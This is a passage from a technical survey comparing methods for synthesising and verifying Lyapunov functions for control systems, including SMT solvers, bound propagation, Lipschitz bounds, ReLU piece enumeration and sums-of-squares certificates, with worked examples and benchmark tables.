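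Fossil still failed in three runs out of ten, and in successful runs the solver took 93 seconds on average. The framework paper lists a mean verification time of 19 seconds for the same network and success rate. Neither table names the solver. A linear B on a linear system gives linear constraints, except perhaps for the domain boundary, and exact solvers handle these far better than general polynomials. The example is therefore weak evidence that Fossil can handle nonlinear systems with eight variables.

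Peruffo and colleagues had used the same eight-dimensional system, with Z3, and consistently found a barrier function in 100 runs. As printed, though, their unsafe ball is centred about 5.7 from the origin, and the domain has a radius of only 4. The unsafe set is then entirely outside the domain, so no trajectory inside the domain could enter it.

### Why the loop may never end

Fossil stops after ten rounds unless the user changes the limit. Without a limit, the loop could run forever, even when a valid certificate exists.

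Counterexamples can cluster, for instance. In the two-neuron example on the disc of radius 100, a counterexample at (x, 2) shows only that c must exceed x²/4, but a valid c must exceed 2499. Suppose the learner always stops just above the latest bound, and each new counterexample lies halfway between the previous one and the edge of the disc. Then c rises in ever smaller steps and never becomes valid. The consolidator's extra points and a margin in the loss make such a sequence less likely, but they don't rule it out for every system.

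Synthesis can also fail because of the solver. If the solver times out, it returns neither a proof nor a counterexample, so the learner has no new data to train on. dReal may also return a spurious counterexample to a valid candidate, which sends the candidate back for more training. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may then never terminate, even though the learner has already found a valid function.

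Finally, the template may contain no valid function. Every candidate then has a genuine counterexample, and neither more rounds nor more samples can help. A short calculation sometimes reveals this.

### A sample system that square layers cannot certify

The first sample configuration in the 2.0 paper is such a case. The system is

ẋ₀ = x₁ − x₀³, ẋ₁ = −x₀

on the unit disc, with one layer of five square neurons and Z3 as the verifier. The origin is asymptotically stable. For V = x₀² + x₁², V̇ = −2x₀⁴, so the distance from the origin never grows. It stops shrinking only where x₀ = 0, and there ẋ₀ = x₁, so the trajectory leaves this line at once unless it is already at the origin. This argument, known as the invariance principle, proves convergence. But V fails the third Lyapunov condition, which requires V̇ to be strictly negative.

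No other quadratic function does better. Without biases, the five neurons can only give V = ax₀² + bx₀x₁ + cx₁², and its derivative is

V̇ = −bx₀² + 2(a − c)x₀x₁ + bx₁² − 2ax₀⁴ − bx₀³x₁.

Close to the origin the three quadratic terms outweigh the others, so their sum must not be positive anywhere. The coefficients of x₀² and x₁² are −b and b, and neither can be positive, so b = 0. That leaves 2(a − c)x₀x₁, which is positive in two of the four quadrants unless a = c. The quadratic part therefore vanishes, and V̇ = −2ax₀⁴. This is zero at every state with x₀ = 0, so a state such as (0, 0.5) is a genuine counterexample.

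More square layers do not help either. Without biases, every term of V has the same degree m. The terms of lowest degree in V̇ then give the rate at which V changes under the pure rotation ẋ₀ = x₁, ẋ₁ = −x₀. After a full turn V is back at its starting value, so this rate averages zero around each circle. Near the origin it must not be positive anywhere, so it has to be zero everywhere. V is then constant on circles, which means V = a(x₀² + x₁²)^(m/2), and

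V̇ = −am(x₀² + x₁²)^(m/2 − 1)x₀⁴.

This is again zero on the line x₀ = 0, whatever the width or depth of the network.

Edwards and colleagues print the configuration without its result, as does the journal account. If Z3 checks the strict conditions, the run cannot succeed. The 2.0 paper's pseudocode tests for V̇ ≥ 0 without excluding the origin, so read literally it would reject every candidate on the full disc, even valid ones. The sample in oxford-oxcav's README instead uses dReal and replaces the second equation with ẋ₁ = u, where u is a controller to be learned. With u = −x₀ − x₁, this is the system for which ½x² + ½y² gave a proof on the whole plane.

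Cutting a hole in the domain changes the answer for the original system too. For states between 0.01 and 1 from the origin,

V = x₀² − 0.0001x₀x₁ + x₁²

is positive and V̇ is strictly negative, so a square network can pass the check there. The margin is tiny. At some states on the inner edge, V̇ is only −5 × 10⁻⁹, and with the δ of 10⁻⁶ that Peruffo and colleagues used, dReal could still return "δ-sat". Rounding the coefficients to three decimals would remove the middle term and bring back the counterexamples on the line x₀ = 0. Inside the hole, V̇ is positive at some states, for instance at (0.005, 0).

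On the full disc, a term of higher degree solves the problem. Let V = x₀² + x₁² − 0.5x₀x₁³. On the unit disc |x₀x₁| is at most ½, so V is at least 0.75(x₀² + x₁²). The derivative is

V̇ = −2x₀⁴ + 1.5x₀²x₁² − 0.5x₁⁴ + 0.5x₀³x₁³.

The last term is at most 0.25x₀²x₁², so V̇ ≤ −2x₀⁴ + 1.75x₀²x₁² − 0.5x₁⁴. This bound is a quadratic form in x₀² and x₁², and is negative away from the origin because 1.75² is less than 4 · 2 · 0.5. V therefore meets all three conditions, and Z3 could check it exactly. V mixes terms of degree 2 and degree 4, so a stack of bias-free square layers cannot represent it, but the layers of Peruffo and colleagues can because they give different neurons different powers.

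## dReal compared with bound propagation and exact ReLU methods

Since Fossil spends most of its time in the solver, a faster verifier would help it more than a faster learner. Fast verifiers for neural networks already existed in machine learning, and α,β-CROWN is among the best. But they could not handle V̇ in continuous time because it contains the derivatives of the network's activation functions. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, added support for these derivatives to α,β-CROWN and timed it against dReal on the same trained controllers and Lyapunov functions.

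| System | State variables | dReal (s) | α,β-CROWN (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 | 3.94 | 9,966 |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 | 3.00 | 120 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1,480 | 3.64 | 406 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 1,709 | 3.94 | 434 |
| Path tracking, loose steering limit | 2 | 114 | 3.77 | 30 |
| Path tracking, tight steering limit | 2 | 142 | 3.67 | 39 |
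| Pole on a cart | 4 | no result | 76,443 | – |

Li and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN as 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, although the smallest ratio in their results is 30. All six comparisons use systems with only two state variables. On a system with four, dReal returned no answer and α,β-CROWN took 21 hours. On a planar drone with six variables, α,β-CROWN ran for 58 hours and proved only that trajectories cannot leave one sublevel set. Two other six-variable systems have no proof, but a gradient search found no counterexample. For a drone with 12 variables, the evidence is a million simulated trajectories.

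The paper doesn't give the network sizes or the hardware. dReal runs only on CPUs and α,β-CROWN normally uses a GPU, so hardware probably explains some of the gap. How the sublevel sets are chosen may also explain some of it. Like LyZNet, the method proves that V̇ < 0 between two levels c₁ and c₂. The usual way to find the best levels is to repeat the whole check for many trial values, but Li and colleagues adjust the levels during a single run. When α,β-CROWN finds a counterexample near one of the levels, the method moves that level past the counterexample. Everything proved so far remains valid because the set to check has become smaller.

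### Linear bounds carried through the layers

The main reason for the speed is a better kind of bound, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The verifier must prove F(x) > 0 on a box, where F consists of simple operations such as weighted sums, products and tanh. For each operation, it finds one linear function below the operation and one above it. Substituting these from layer to layer gives a single linear function of the state that lies below F on the whole box. The minimum of this function is at a corner of the box, and the signs of the coefficients determine which one. If the minimum is positive, F is positive on the whole box. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and repeats the process on the smaller boxes, where the linear functions fit more closely.

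A small example shows the difference from interval arithmetic. Let the system be ẋ = tanh(x) + u with the controller u = −tanh(2x), and let V = ½x². Then

V̇ = −x · N(x), where N(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x).

On the box 0.2 ≤ x ≤ 0.6, x is positive, so it is enough to show N > 0. Interval arithmetic bounds tanh(2x) below by 0.380 and tanh(x) above by 0.537, which gives a lower bound of −0.157 for N. This bound uses x = 0.2 in one neuron and x = 0.6 in the other.

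For positive inputs, the graph of tanh bends downwards, so it lies above its chords and below its tangents. A chord for the first neuron and the tangent at 0.4 for the second give

- tanh(2x) ≥ 0.153 + 1.134x,
- tanh(x) ≤ 0.038 + 0.856x.

Subtracting gives N(x) ≥ 0.115 + 0.278x, which is at least 0.170 on the box. This is close to the true minimum of 0.183 because both neurons' bounds still contain x, so most of the x terms cancel before the verifier computes the worst case.

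Interval arithmetic can also prove N > 0, but it has to split the box into three pieces. In one dimension this hardly matters. If each of six variables needed three pieces, there would be 729 boxes instead of one. dReal's pruning can avoid some of this work, but it relies on the same interval bounds.

V̇ also contains the slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(p), whose graph is a bell curve. Li and colleagues derive chords and tangents for this curve directly, which avoids adding up the errors from bounding tanh first and then its square. V̇ also multiplies these slopes by one another and by the vector field, and these products are harder to bound. Linear functions bound a product poorly on a wide box, which Li and colleagues give as the reason their checks become so slow in higher dimensions.

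### Proving an inequality from a slope limit

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses a Lipschitz bound instead. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its values at any two states never differ by more than K times the distance between them, so evaluating it at one state bounds its values in a neighbourhood of that state.

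In the example above, tanh is never steeper than 1, so tanh(2x) changes by at most 2 per unit of x and tanh(x) by at most 1. This gives K = 3 for N. At the four points 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55, the smallest value of N is 0.217. Every x in the box is within 0.05 of one of these points, so N(x) is at most 0.15 below the value at that point. Hence N ≥ 0.067 on the whole box, so the four evaluations prove the inequality for every state in it.

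Using derivatives reduces the work further. At x = 0.4, N is 0.284 and its slope is 0.262, and the second derivative of N never exceeds 3.85 in size. So on the whole box

N ≥ 0.284 − 0.262 · 0.2 − ½ · 3.85 · 0.2² ≈ 0.155,

and a single point is enough. The error of the first bound shrinks in proportion to the width of the box, and the error of the second in proportion to the width squared. In the worst case, reaching an accuracy of δ with n variables takes a number of boxes that grows like (1/δ)ⁿ with the first bound and like (1/δ)^(n/2) with the second. Both are exponential in n.

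An ordinary trained network may have a huge Lipschitz constant, which would make these bounds useless. Wei and colleagues therefore build each layer so that it cannot increase distances, and set the whole network's Lipschitz constant with a scaling factor. This restricts V little, because a Lyapunov function remains valid when multiplied by a positive number.

They compared their method with dReal and α,β-CROWN on a desktop with an Intel Core i9-13900K processor and an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU. The table gives the times for checking the V̇ condition when V has one hidden layer of 128 tanh neurons. Each dReal time is an average over whichever of the four trials finished.

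| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN (GPU) | Lipschitz method (CPU) | Lipschitz method (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 989 s, two trials over 1 h | 4.4 s | 0.8 s | 0.7 s |
| Path following | 2 | 3.8 s | failed | 1.5 s | 1.9 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 107 s, three trials over 1 h | failed | 1.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | over 4 h | failed | 89 s | 13 s |
| Planar drone | 6 | over 6 h | failed | 1.9 h | 8.4 min |
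| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | failed | over 12 h | 9.5 h |

The two right-hand columns show how much of the speedup comes from the GPU and how much from the method. The GPU makes almost no difference on the systems with two or three variables, but it speeds up the check about 7 times for the pole on a cart and 14 times for the drone. For the pole on a cart, the CPU version was already more than 160 times faster than dReal, so most of the gap with dReal comes from the bounds. For path following, where dReal did well, dReal and the CPU version differ by only a factor of 2.5.

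Adding hidden layers worsened dReal's performance more than that of the other methods. With two or three hidden layers, dReal ran for more than an hour on the pendulum and ran out of memory on path following and the third-order system. The Lipschitz method still took under a second on the pendulum. dReal was faster than α,β-CROWN on the simplest query, V > 0 for the pendulum with one hidden layer, taking 0.06 seconds compared with 0.93.

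α,β-CROWN's failures were numerical errors in the bounds, except on the robot arm, where it stopped with an internal error. Wei and colleagues also gave all three tools a harder condition than usual, since V has to decrease for every disturbance up to a given size. The proof then shows only that trajectories end up near the equilibrium.

### ReLU networks

A ReLU neuron with input p outputs max(0, p), so a ReLU network is piecewise linear. If V is a ReLU network, it has no gradient where a neuron switches on or off, which is why Chang and colleagues avoided such networks. Inside each linear piece, the gradient is constant, so V̇ is a fixed linear combination of the components of f.

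For the planar system ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y on the square |x|, |y| ≤ 10, four ReLU neurons are enough. Since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), they can represent

V = |x| + 10|y|.

The pieces are the four quadrants. Where x and y are positive, the gradient is (1, 10) and

V̇ = −x + xy − 10y = −x − (10 − x)y,

which is negative for 0 < x ≤ 10. Where x is positive and y is negative, V̇ = −x − (10 + x)|y|, which is also negative. The other two quadrants follow by symmetry.

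On the axes, one uses V's rate of change as the trajectory moves forward from the kink. This rate equals the gradient in the piece the trajectory enters, multiplied by f. On the y-axis, for example, the trajectory moves straight towards the origin and V falls at the rate 10|y|.

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, state that V̇ only has to be negative inside the pieces and that the kinks need no separate check. This is not true in three dimensions. Suppose that near the plane z = 1

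The function is V = z + max(0, z − 1), and the system is ẋ = −y, ẏ = x, ż = −(x² + y² − 1)² − (z − 1)².

V decreases at every state above or below the plane, but the trajectory from (1, 0, 1) circles in the plane forever, and V stays constant along it. The theorem becomes correct if V̇ must also be negative on the boundary of each piece, using that piece's gradient. The tool's bounds include these boundaries, so the mistake in the theorem should not lead to false proofs.

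### Finding and checking every piece

The number of pieces determines how practical the approach is. Each neuron in the first layer switches along a line, or a hyperplane in higher dimensions, and n lines cut the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, which is 56 for ten neurons. Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026) tested two ten-neuron networks that had 54 and 55 pieces in the domain. They had introduced the tool in May in an earlier paper, also called *Hyperlyve*.

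Hyperlyve starts from one piece and records which neurons are on. It finds which hyperplanes form the sides of the piece, then crosses each side by switching the corresponding neuron. To test whether a piece exists beyond a side, it looks for the largest ball that fits there. It keeps a list of on/off patterns so that it doesn't visit a piece twice. In a deeper network, the second layer's inputs are linear within each piece of the first layer, so the same procedure can subdivide each piece separately. Many processor cores can subdivide different pieces at the same time without exchanging information.

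Checking V > 0 then only requires evaluating V at every corner except the origin, because a linear function on a bounded piece has its minimum at a corner. Even so, Yarbrough and colleagues prove that deciding positivity for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. The V̇ condition still requires bounds on the nonlinear function f, but no longer on the network.

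The May version handled networks with one hidden layer. On a four-variable system of coupled oscillators, it checked a network with 80 neurons and 876,655 pieces in 25 minutes and found no counterexample. α,β-CROWN, running on an Nvidia A100 GPU, proved nothing about this network in two hours. In the test with the most variables (ten, with 1,024 pieces), Hyperlyve took 115 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 740. The system in that test, ẋᵢ = −xᵢ³, is easy to prove stable by hand because V = |x₁| + … + |x₁₀| falls at the rate |x₁|³ + … + |x₁₀|³.

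The May version could miss a violation, so these times do not compare two proofs. It searched for the largest V̇ in each piece with an optimiser started from sampled states, which is certain to find the maximum only as the samples become infinitely dense. The November version uses linear bounds like those of α,β-CROWN. It also handles deep networks and trains them in a CEGIS loop.

Yarbrough and colleagues compared this version with three other tools, each of which used its own type of network. Fossil and LyZNet both used dReal. The tests ran on a 64-core AMD processor, and the method of Li and colleagues also used a GPU. The table gives times in seconds, with a limit of one hour. The times for Li and colleagues include the stage that estimates the region.

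| System | State variables | Fossil | LyZNet | Li and colleagues | Hyperlyve | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar system, \|x\| ≤ 10 | 2 | 11.6 | 225 | 410 | 8.3 | 73 |
| Planar system, \|x\| ≤ 100 | 2 | timeout | 175 | timeout | 19 | 246 |
| Pendulum with network controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 | 37 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | timeout | 251 | 425 | 43 | 10,868 |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | timeout | timeout | error | 3,194 | 3,010 |
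| Epidemic in 4 places | 4 | 3.1 | timeout | – | 6.3 | 167 |
| Epidemic in 10 places | 10 | timeout | – | – | 77 | 107 |

The robot arm is the most impressive result, though it took 53 of the 60 minutes allowed. The number of pieces is a poor predictor of running time, since the Lorenz network had over three times as many and took 43 seconds. The arm's vector field, which includes a controller with four layers of 64 tanh neurons, is much harder to bound.

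The epidemic model is easy for its size. Its ten variables are infection levels between 0 and 1. If a small outbreak dies out exponentially, some weighted sum of these levels is a Lyapunov function on this domain, and that sum has only one linear piece.

Yarbrough and colleagues also see an advantage in Hyperlyve certifying the whole domain, while LyZNet and the method of Li and colleagues certify a region of attraction inside it. But trajectories can leave such a domain, as in the earlier van der Pol example. In the second row, where y ranges up to 10, ẋ = 900 at (100, 10), so the trajectory from that point leaves the box immediately and the box is not a region of attraction.

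### Mixed-integer programming

Another way to check a ReLU network is to leave the search through its on/off patterns to an optimiser. Suppose a neuron's input p lies between L < 0 and U > 0. A variable a that must be 0 or 1 then describes its output h exactly:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ p,
- h ≤ Ua and h ≤ p − L(1 − a).

If a = 1, these inequalities force h = p, and if a = 0, they force h = 0. The optimiser first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear and gives a bound on the worst violation. If the bound is inconclusive, it fixes a for one neuron at a time and solves again, so it splits on neurons instead of on boxes of states. With k undecided neurons there can be 2ᵏ combinations, but the bounds usually eliminate most of them early.

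The standard mixed-integer formulation allows only linear constraints, apart from requiring some variables to be 0 or 1. A nonlinear vector field must therefore be replaced by linear bounds with a guaranteed error, or the proof covers only an approximation of the system. Wei and colleagues note that researchers have mainly used this method in discrete time. In discrete time, the Lyapunov condition compares V at two successive states and needs no gradient.

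Wu and colleagues verified their discrete-time controllers in this way. Li and colleagues compared their method with the two-stage method on the cart-pole system. Wu's method succeeded in all five runs, but its regions had an average volume of 0.02, compared with 306 for the two-stage method. The two methods also train differently, so this gap does not isolate the effect of the verifiers.

### What an SMT solver still does better

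An SMT solver accepts almost any formula. For example, dReal accepts LyZNet's implication "wherever W(x) ≤ c₁, V_P(x) ≤ c" and the switching conditions of Huang and colleagues as written. By contrast, α,β-CROWN needed new code before it could check V̇ for tanh networks. Wei and colleagues also had to replace the excluded balls with boxes, because α,β-CROWN accepts only linear constraints on the state.

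dReal's timeouts also say little about Z3. In the table above, Fossil failed on the Lorenz system with ten square neurons and dReal. The parameters there make the origin stable, and

V = x²/10 + y² + z² gives V̇ = −2x² + 3xy − 2y² − 16z²/3,

which is negative everywhere except at the origin. Square neurons can represent this V, and Z3 could prove the inequality on the whole space without excluding anything. The planar system with |x| ≤ 100 is similar, since x² + 2600y² is valid on that box, and Abate and colleagues needed only seconds with Z3 on a disc of the same radius. The epidemic model has a valid V with a single square neuron, namely the square of the weighted sum.

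A comparison that leaves out Z3 understates how well SMT solvers perform on polynomial systems with few variables. Z3 cannot handle the pendulum or the robot arm because their equations contain sines.

### Rounding and the strength of a proof

Proofs from the fast verifiers are also less certain. Rounding cannot cause a false proof in Z3 or dReal, but it can in α,β-CROWN, which uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic and can compute a lower bound slightly higher than the true one. In 32-bit arithmetic, the error on a number near 1 can be about 6 × 10⁻⁸. This rarely matters far from the equilibrium, but at a distance of 10⁻⁴ from it, V̇ is often only about −10⁻⁸, and rounding can change its sign.

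| Verifier | Arithmetic | What a positive answer proves | Excluded near the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | exact | the condition itself | only the equilibrium |
| dReal | rounded outwards | the condition itself | about 10⁻⁴ with Fossil, 10⁻² with LyZNet |
| α,β-CROWN (Li and colleagues) | ordinary floating point | the condition, apart from rounding | a sublevel set, under 0.1% of the region |
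| Lipschitz method | ordinary floating point | the condition to within 10⁻⁶, apart from rounding | a ball of radius 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Hyperlyve, November version | ordinary floating point | the condition, apart from rounding and very thin pieces | 10⁻⁶ |

LyZNet covers its excluded region with a separate argument, and the other tools that exclude one leave it open.

dReal may reject a valid V because of its tolerance δ, but it never accepts an invalid one. The tolerance in the Lipschitz method of Wei and colleagues can let it accept an invalid V, because the search also reports success when its upper and lower estimates of the worst case are within 10⁻⁶ of each other, even if the lower estimate is slightly negative. This is harmless for the pendulum, where they require V̇ ≤ −0.02‖x‖ outside a ball of radius 0.3, which leaves a margin of at least 0.006. For the drone they require only V̇ ≤ −10⁻⁶‖x‖,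 so if the search ends by this rule, V̇ could be slightly positive at states within distance 1 of the origin, which make up much of the domain. Accepting only runs with a non-negative lower estimate would remove the problem.

Hyperlyve's proof of completeness assumes exact arithmetic. The program skips any piece whose largest inscribed ball is smaller than a set tolerance, so it would miss a violation of the V̇ condition there. However, a piecewise-linear V makes a very small excluded region possible. For ẋ = −x at x = 10⁻⁶, V = |x| gives V̇ = −10⁻⁶, while V = x² gives only −2 × 10⁻¹².

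Any verifier can also miss a modelling mistake when the query excludes a region around the origin. Li and colleagues found that the published Neural Lyapunov Control code for path following uses a controller with no bias term, so it outputs zero at the origin, although following a circle requires constant steering. The origin is therefore not an equilibrium, but V̇ may have the wrong sign only inside the ball that the query excludes.

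In a CEGIS loop, only the last check has to be rigorous, so a fast verifier can reject most candidates without making the final result less certain. But the last check is often the longest, so dReal still has difficulty with large networks even when a faster verifier runs first.

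## Replacing the network by a shorter formula before the check

Even a faster verifier has to work through the whole expression for V̇, so shortening that expression also saves time. A short formula can replace the network because the deployed system never runs V.

### Fitting a formula to a trained network

Feng, Zou and Shi (2024) present CoNSAL in *Combining Neural Networks and Symbolic Regression for Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery*. The method first trains a network as V in the usual way, then uses symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fits the network's outputs at sampled states.

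CoNSAL searches for counterexamples using the formula rather than the network. A Lyapunov condition can only switch from satisfied to violated where V or V̇ passes through zero, so the method computes such roots numerically and tests states near them. It adds the counterexamples to the network's training data and repeats the loop until the search finds no more. Root finding can't prove that none remain, so an SMT solver makes the final check.

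For a pendulum, CoNSAL found

V = 1 − cos x₁ + 0.254x₂²,

where x₁ is the angle and x₂ the angular velocity. This is the pendulum's energy, up to a constant factor and rounding. If the equations are ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −a sin x₁ − bx₂, a coefficient c in place of 0.254 gives

V̇ = (1 − 2ac)x₂ sin x₁ − 2bcx₂².

The first term vanishes only if c is exactly 1/(2a). Otherwise it outweighs the second at some states with small x₂. With the printed coefficient, V̇ is about +0.0001, roughly the tolerance of the final SMT check, near x₁ = π/2, x₂ = 0.065. Even with the exact coefficient, V̇ = 0 wherever x₂ = 0. The check that this formula passed must therefore have been weaker than V̇ < 0, and proving convergence also requires the invariance principle.

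A proof for the formula does not apply to the network, because two functions can have nearly equal values but very different slopes. For example, adding 0.001 sin(1000x) to V changes its value by at most 0.001 but its gradient by up to 1. The network may therefore violate a condition that the formula satisfies, but this is harmless because the user keeps only the formula.

### Generating formulas directly

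In *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) skip the intermediate network. They train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to read a system's equations and write a formula for V one symbol at a time, using +, −, ×, sin, cos and the state variables.

*Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024) describes an earlier transformer trained on a large collection of systems with known Lyapunov functions. When Zou and colleagues had it tested on their systems, it succeeded only on small, globally stable ones. Their own generator is trained from scratch on each system by reinforcement learning. It generates 500 formulas in each round. A formula that omits a state variable gets no reward, and any other gets 1/(1 + L), where L is the average violation of the Lyapunov conditions at sampled states.

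The search needs only one valid formula, so the generator learns only from the best 10% of each batch. On a three-variable system, the success rate was 67% with this method, compared with 33% when the generator learned from the best half and zero when it learned from the whole batch. A genetic algorithm also recombines the formulas, which cut search time on a six-variable system from 8,399 to 2,467 seconds.

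During the search, a numerical optimiser looks for the lowest V and the highest V̇, and the method samples states around both. dReal makes only the final check. When Zou and colleagues used dReal inside the loop, no run succeeded within four hours. Formulas can be hard to check too, especially the messy ones that the generator produces early on.

The table shows seven of their eleven main results. Success rates are over five random seeds.

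| System | Variables | V | Search (s) | dReal (s) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | x₁² + x₂² | 126 | 0.001 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 2(1 − cos x₁) + x₂² | 288 | 0.001 | 100% |
| Two generators with line losses | 4 | ω₁² + ω₂² + (ω₂ − sin δ₁ + sin δ₂)² | 3,632 | 621 | 100% |
| Coupled pairs | 6 | x₁² + … + x₆² | 1,667 | 0.007 | 100% |
| Drone rotation | 6 | x₁² + … + x₆² | 3,218 | 0.001 | 80% |
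| Synthetic system | 9 | x₁² + … + x₆² + sin²x₇ + x₈² − cos x₉ + 1 | 27,047 | 6.6 | 60% |
| Coupled pairs | 10 | x₁² + … + x₁₀² | 64,223 | 0.002 | 60% |

The final check is supposed to prove V̇ < −10⁻¹² everywhere outside a ball of radius 0.001. Six of the eleven formulas cannot meet this condition. For example, the van der Pol oscillator has V̇ = −2(1 − x₁²)x₂², which is zero on the whole x₁-axis. The pendulum, the drone and the nine-variable system have the same problem. dReal must have checked a weaker inequality for these systems, so proving convergence also requires the invariance principle, which Zou and colleagues apply to several of them.

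The generator formula is the most interesting result, because Zou and colleagues know of no earlier explicit Lyapunov function for this system. V is positive away from the origin because the angles δ₁ and δ₂ are measured from their average, so δ₂ = −δ₁. Without this relation, V is not positive on the full four-dimensional box, since it is zero whenever ω₁ = ω₂ = 0 and δ₁ = δ₂. At one state on the edge of the domain, with δ₁ = −0.75, V̇ is only about −0.014, and this thin margin may explain part of the 621 seconds.

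### Formulas and networks on six variables

Zou and colleagues timed single dReal checks on the six-variable system of coupled pairs. They compared their formulas, of at most 20 symbols, to a Fossil network with one hidden layer of ten neurons and an Augmented Neural Lyapunov Control network with two hidden layers. The formulas were much quicker to check, and the final one took 7 milliseconds. The researchers warn that networks with fewer than 15 neurons per layer may take hours. On the systems with six or eight variables, neither network tool succeeded within five hours, while the formula generator succeeded in 80% of runs on both. On two-variable systems the network tools were faster, averaging 1.4 and 7.7 seconds compared with the generator's 165, but they failed more often.

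It is easy to see why the formula is so quick to check. Most products in V̇ cancel, which leaves

V̇ = −2(x₁² + … + x₆²) − 0.2x₁x₅² − 0.2x₁²x₃ + 0.2x₂²x₆.

On the domain |xᵢ| ≤ 1, the three cubic terms add up to at most 0.6. A violation V̇ ≥ 0 therefore requires 2xᵢ² ≤ 0.6 for every variable, so |xᵢ| ≤ 0.55. On this smaller box, the cubic terms add up to at most 0.1, which gives |xᵢ| ≤ 0.22. After five such steps the box lies inside the excluded ball, so the solver can settle the query by pruning alone, without splitting the box.

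A network with one layer of six square neurons would have been just as easy to check. It can represent this V exactly, and even with imperfect weights it expands to at most 21 terms. Zou and colleagues list no single square layer among their activation settings for Fossil, and they tuned both network tools on two smaller systems. The comparison shows that short expressions are faster to check than tanh networks, but it is weaker evidence against networks in general.

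The search could also have been much shorter. Solving LyZNet's linear equation PA + AᵀP = −Q with Q = 2I, where I is the identity matrix, gives P = I and therefore the same V almost instantly, whereas the generator took 28 minutes for six variables and about 18 hours for ten. It has an advantage on systems such as the generators, where no standard method supplies the formula.

Length is also not the only thing that matters. In an experiment without the genetic algorithm, random sampling in place of the optimiser led to

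V = x₅² − cos x₂ cos x₃ − cos x₄ − cos x₆ − cos(x₁ + x₄) + 4

for the six-variable system. This is hardly longer than a sum of six squares. But formulas found with random sampling took dReal 15.9 seconds on average, compared with 1.7 for those found with the optimiser.

### Checking with sums of squares

If V and f are polynomials, the check can also avoid SMT solvers. A polynomial that is a sum of squares cannot be negative. To find such a sum, one writes the polynomial as zᵀQz, where z is a list of monomials such as x, y, x² and xy, and looks for a matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues. Matching the coefficients on both sides gives linear equations in the entries of Q. Finding Q is therefore a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that numerical solvers handle well. For a bounded domain g(x) ≥ 0, one looks for a second sum of squares s such that −V̇ − s·g is also a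 sum of squares. Then −V̇ ≥ s·g ≥ 0 on the domain.

The planar system with V = x² + 2500y² on the disc of radius 100 has a certificate short enough to write down:

−V̇ = 0.0002x²(10,000 − x² − y²) + 0.0002(x² − 5000y)² + 0.0002x²y².

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives 2x² − 2x²y + 5000y², which is −V̇. The three terms of the unexpanded right-hand side are non-negative on the disc and are all zero only at the origin. Anyone can check this proof without knowing how the solver found it.

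A numerical solver returns such coefficients only approximately. Suppose it returned s = 0.00020001x² instead of 0.0002x². Then −V̇ − s·g contains the term −0.0001x² and is negative close to the origin on the x-axis, so it cannot be a sum of squares. The error is smaller than the rounding in many printed results. A proof therefore also requires converting the numbers to fractions and confirming the identity and the signs of Q's eigenvalues exactly. Alternatively, Z3 can check V directly, as Abate and colleagues did with the output of SOSTOOLS.

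In *Learning-enabled Polynomial Lyapunov Function Synthesis via High-Accuracy Counterexample-Guided Framework*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2025) put a sum-of-squares verifier into a CEGIS loop. Their learner trains polynomial networks, and the verifier solves semidefinite feasibility problems instead of an SMT query. They report that the method outperforms both SMT-based synthesis with polynomial networks and the traditional sum-of-squares method, which has to find V and the certificate in one optimisation. They also say that plain square networks generalise poorly.

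Multiplying out a polynomial network does not change the function, so unlike in CoNSAL, there is no fitting error. But the proof applies to the polynomial with the coefficients the verifier used, and rounding can make these differ from the coefficients that the trained weights give.

The method is sound once the certificate is exact, but it is not complete, because some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares. A failed search is therefore only weak evidence against V. In the tests of Zou and colleagues, SOSTOOLS took 0.8 seconds on average for two variables and 1.5 for three, but found no certificate for the coupled pairs with six, eight or ten. They attribute this to the hundreds of terms that the local condition adds. But for six variables and V = x₁² + … + x₆² on the unit ball, s = 0.1(x₁² + x₂² + x₅²) works, and Q needs only 27 rows, which is small for a semidefinite solver.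 The failure therefore probably came from the test's set-up rather than a limit of the method.

This method needs new variables and extra equations to handle sines and cosines. On a three-variable system with trigonometric terms, SOSTOOLS took 6,163 seconds on the translated problem, compared with 157 for the generator, and its result proved stability but not convergence.

### What a short formula gives up

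The van der Pol formula x₁² + x₂² certifies the unit disc and nothing larger, because V̇ is positive wherever |x₁| > 1 and x₂ ≠ 0. The true region of attraction is far larger, and LyZNet's network covered almost 95% of it. Li and colleagues also train their networks to certify large regions. But a simple formula can do well if it suits the system. For the six-variable system of coupled pairs, the cubic terms in V̇ add up to at most 0.2 · (4/9)r³ at distance r from the origin, so V̇ stays negative up to r = 22.5, far beyond the box used for the search. Zou and colleagues had estimated r² ≤ 500 from samples, just below the exact limit of 506.25.

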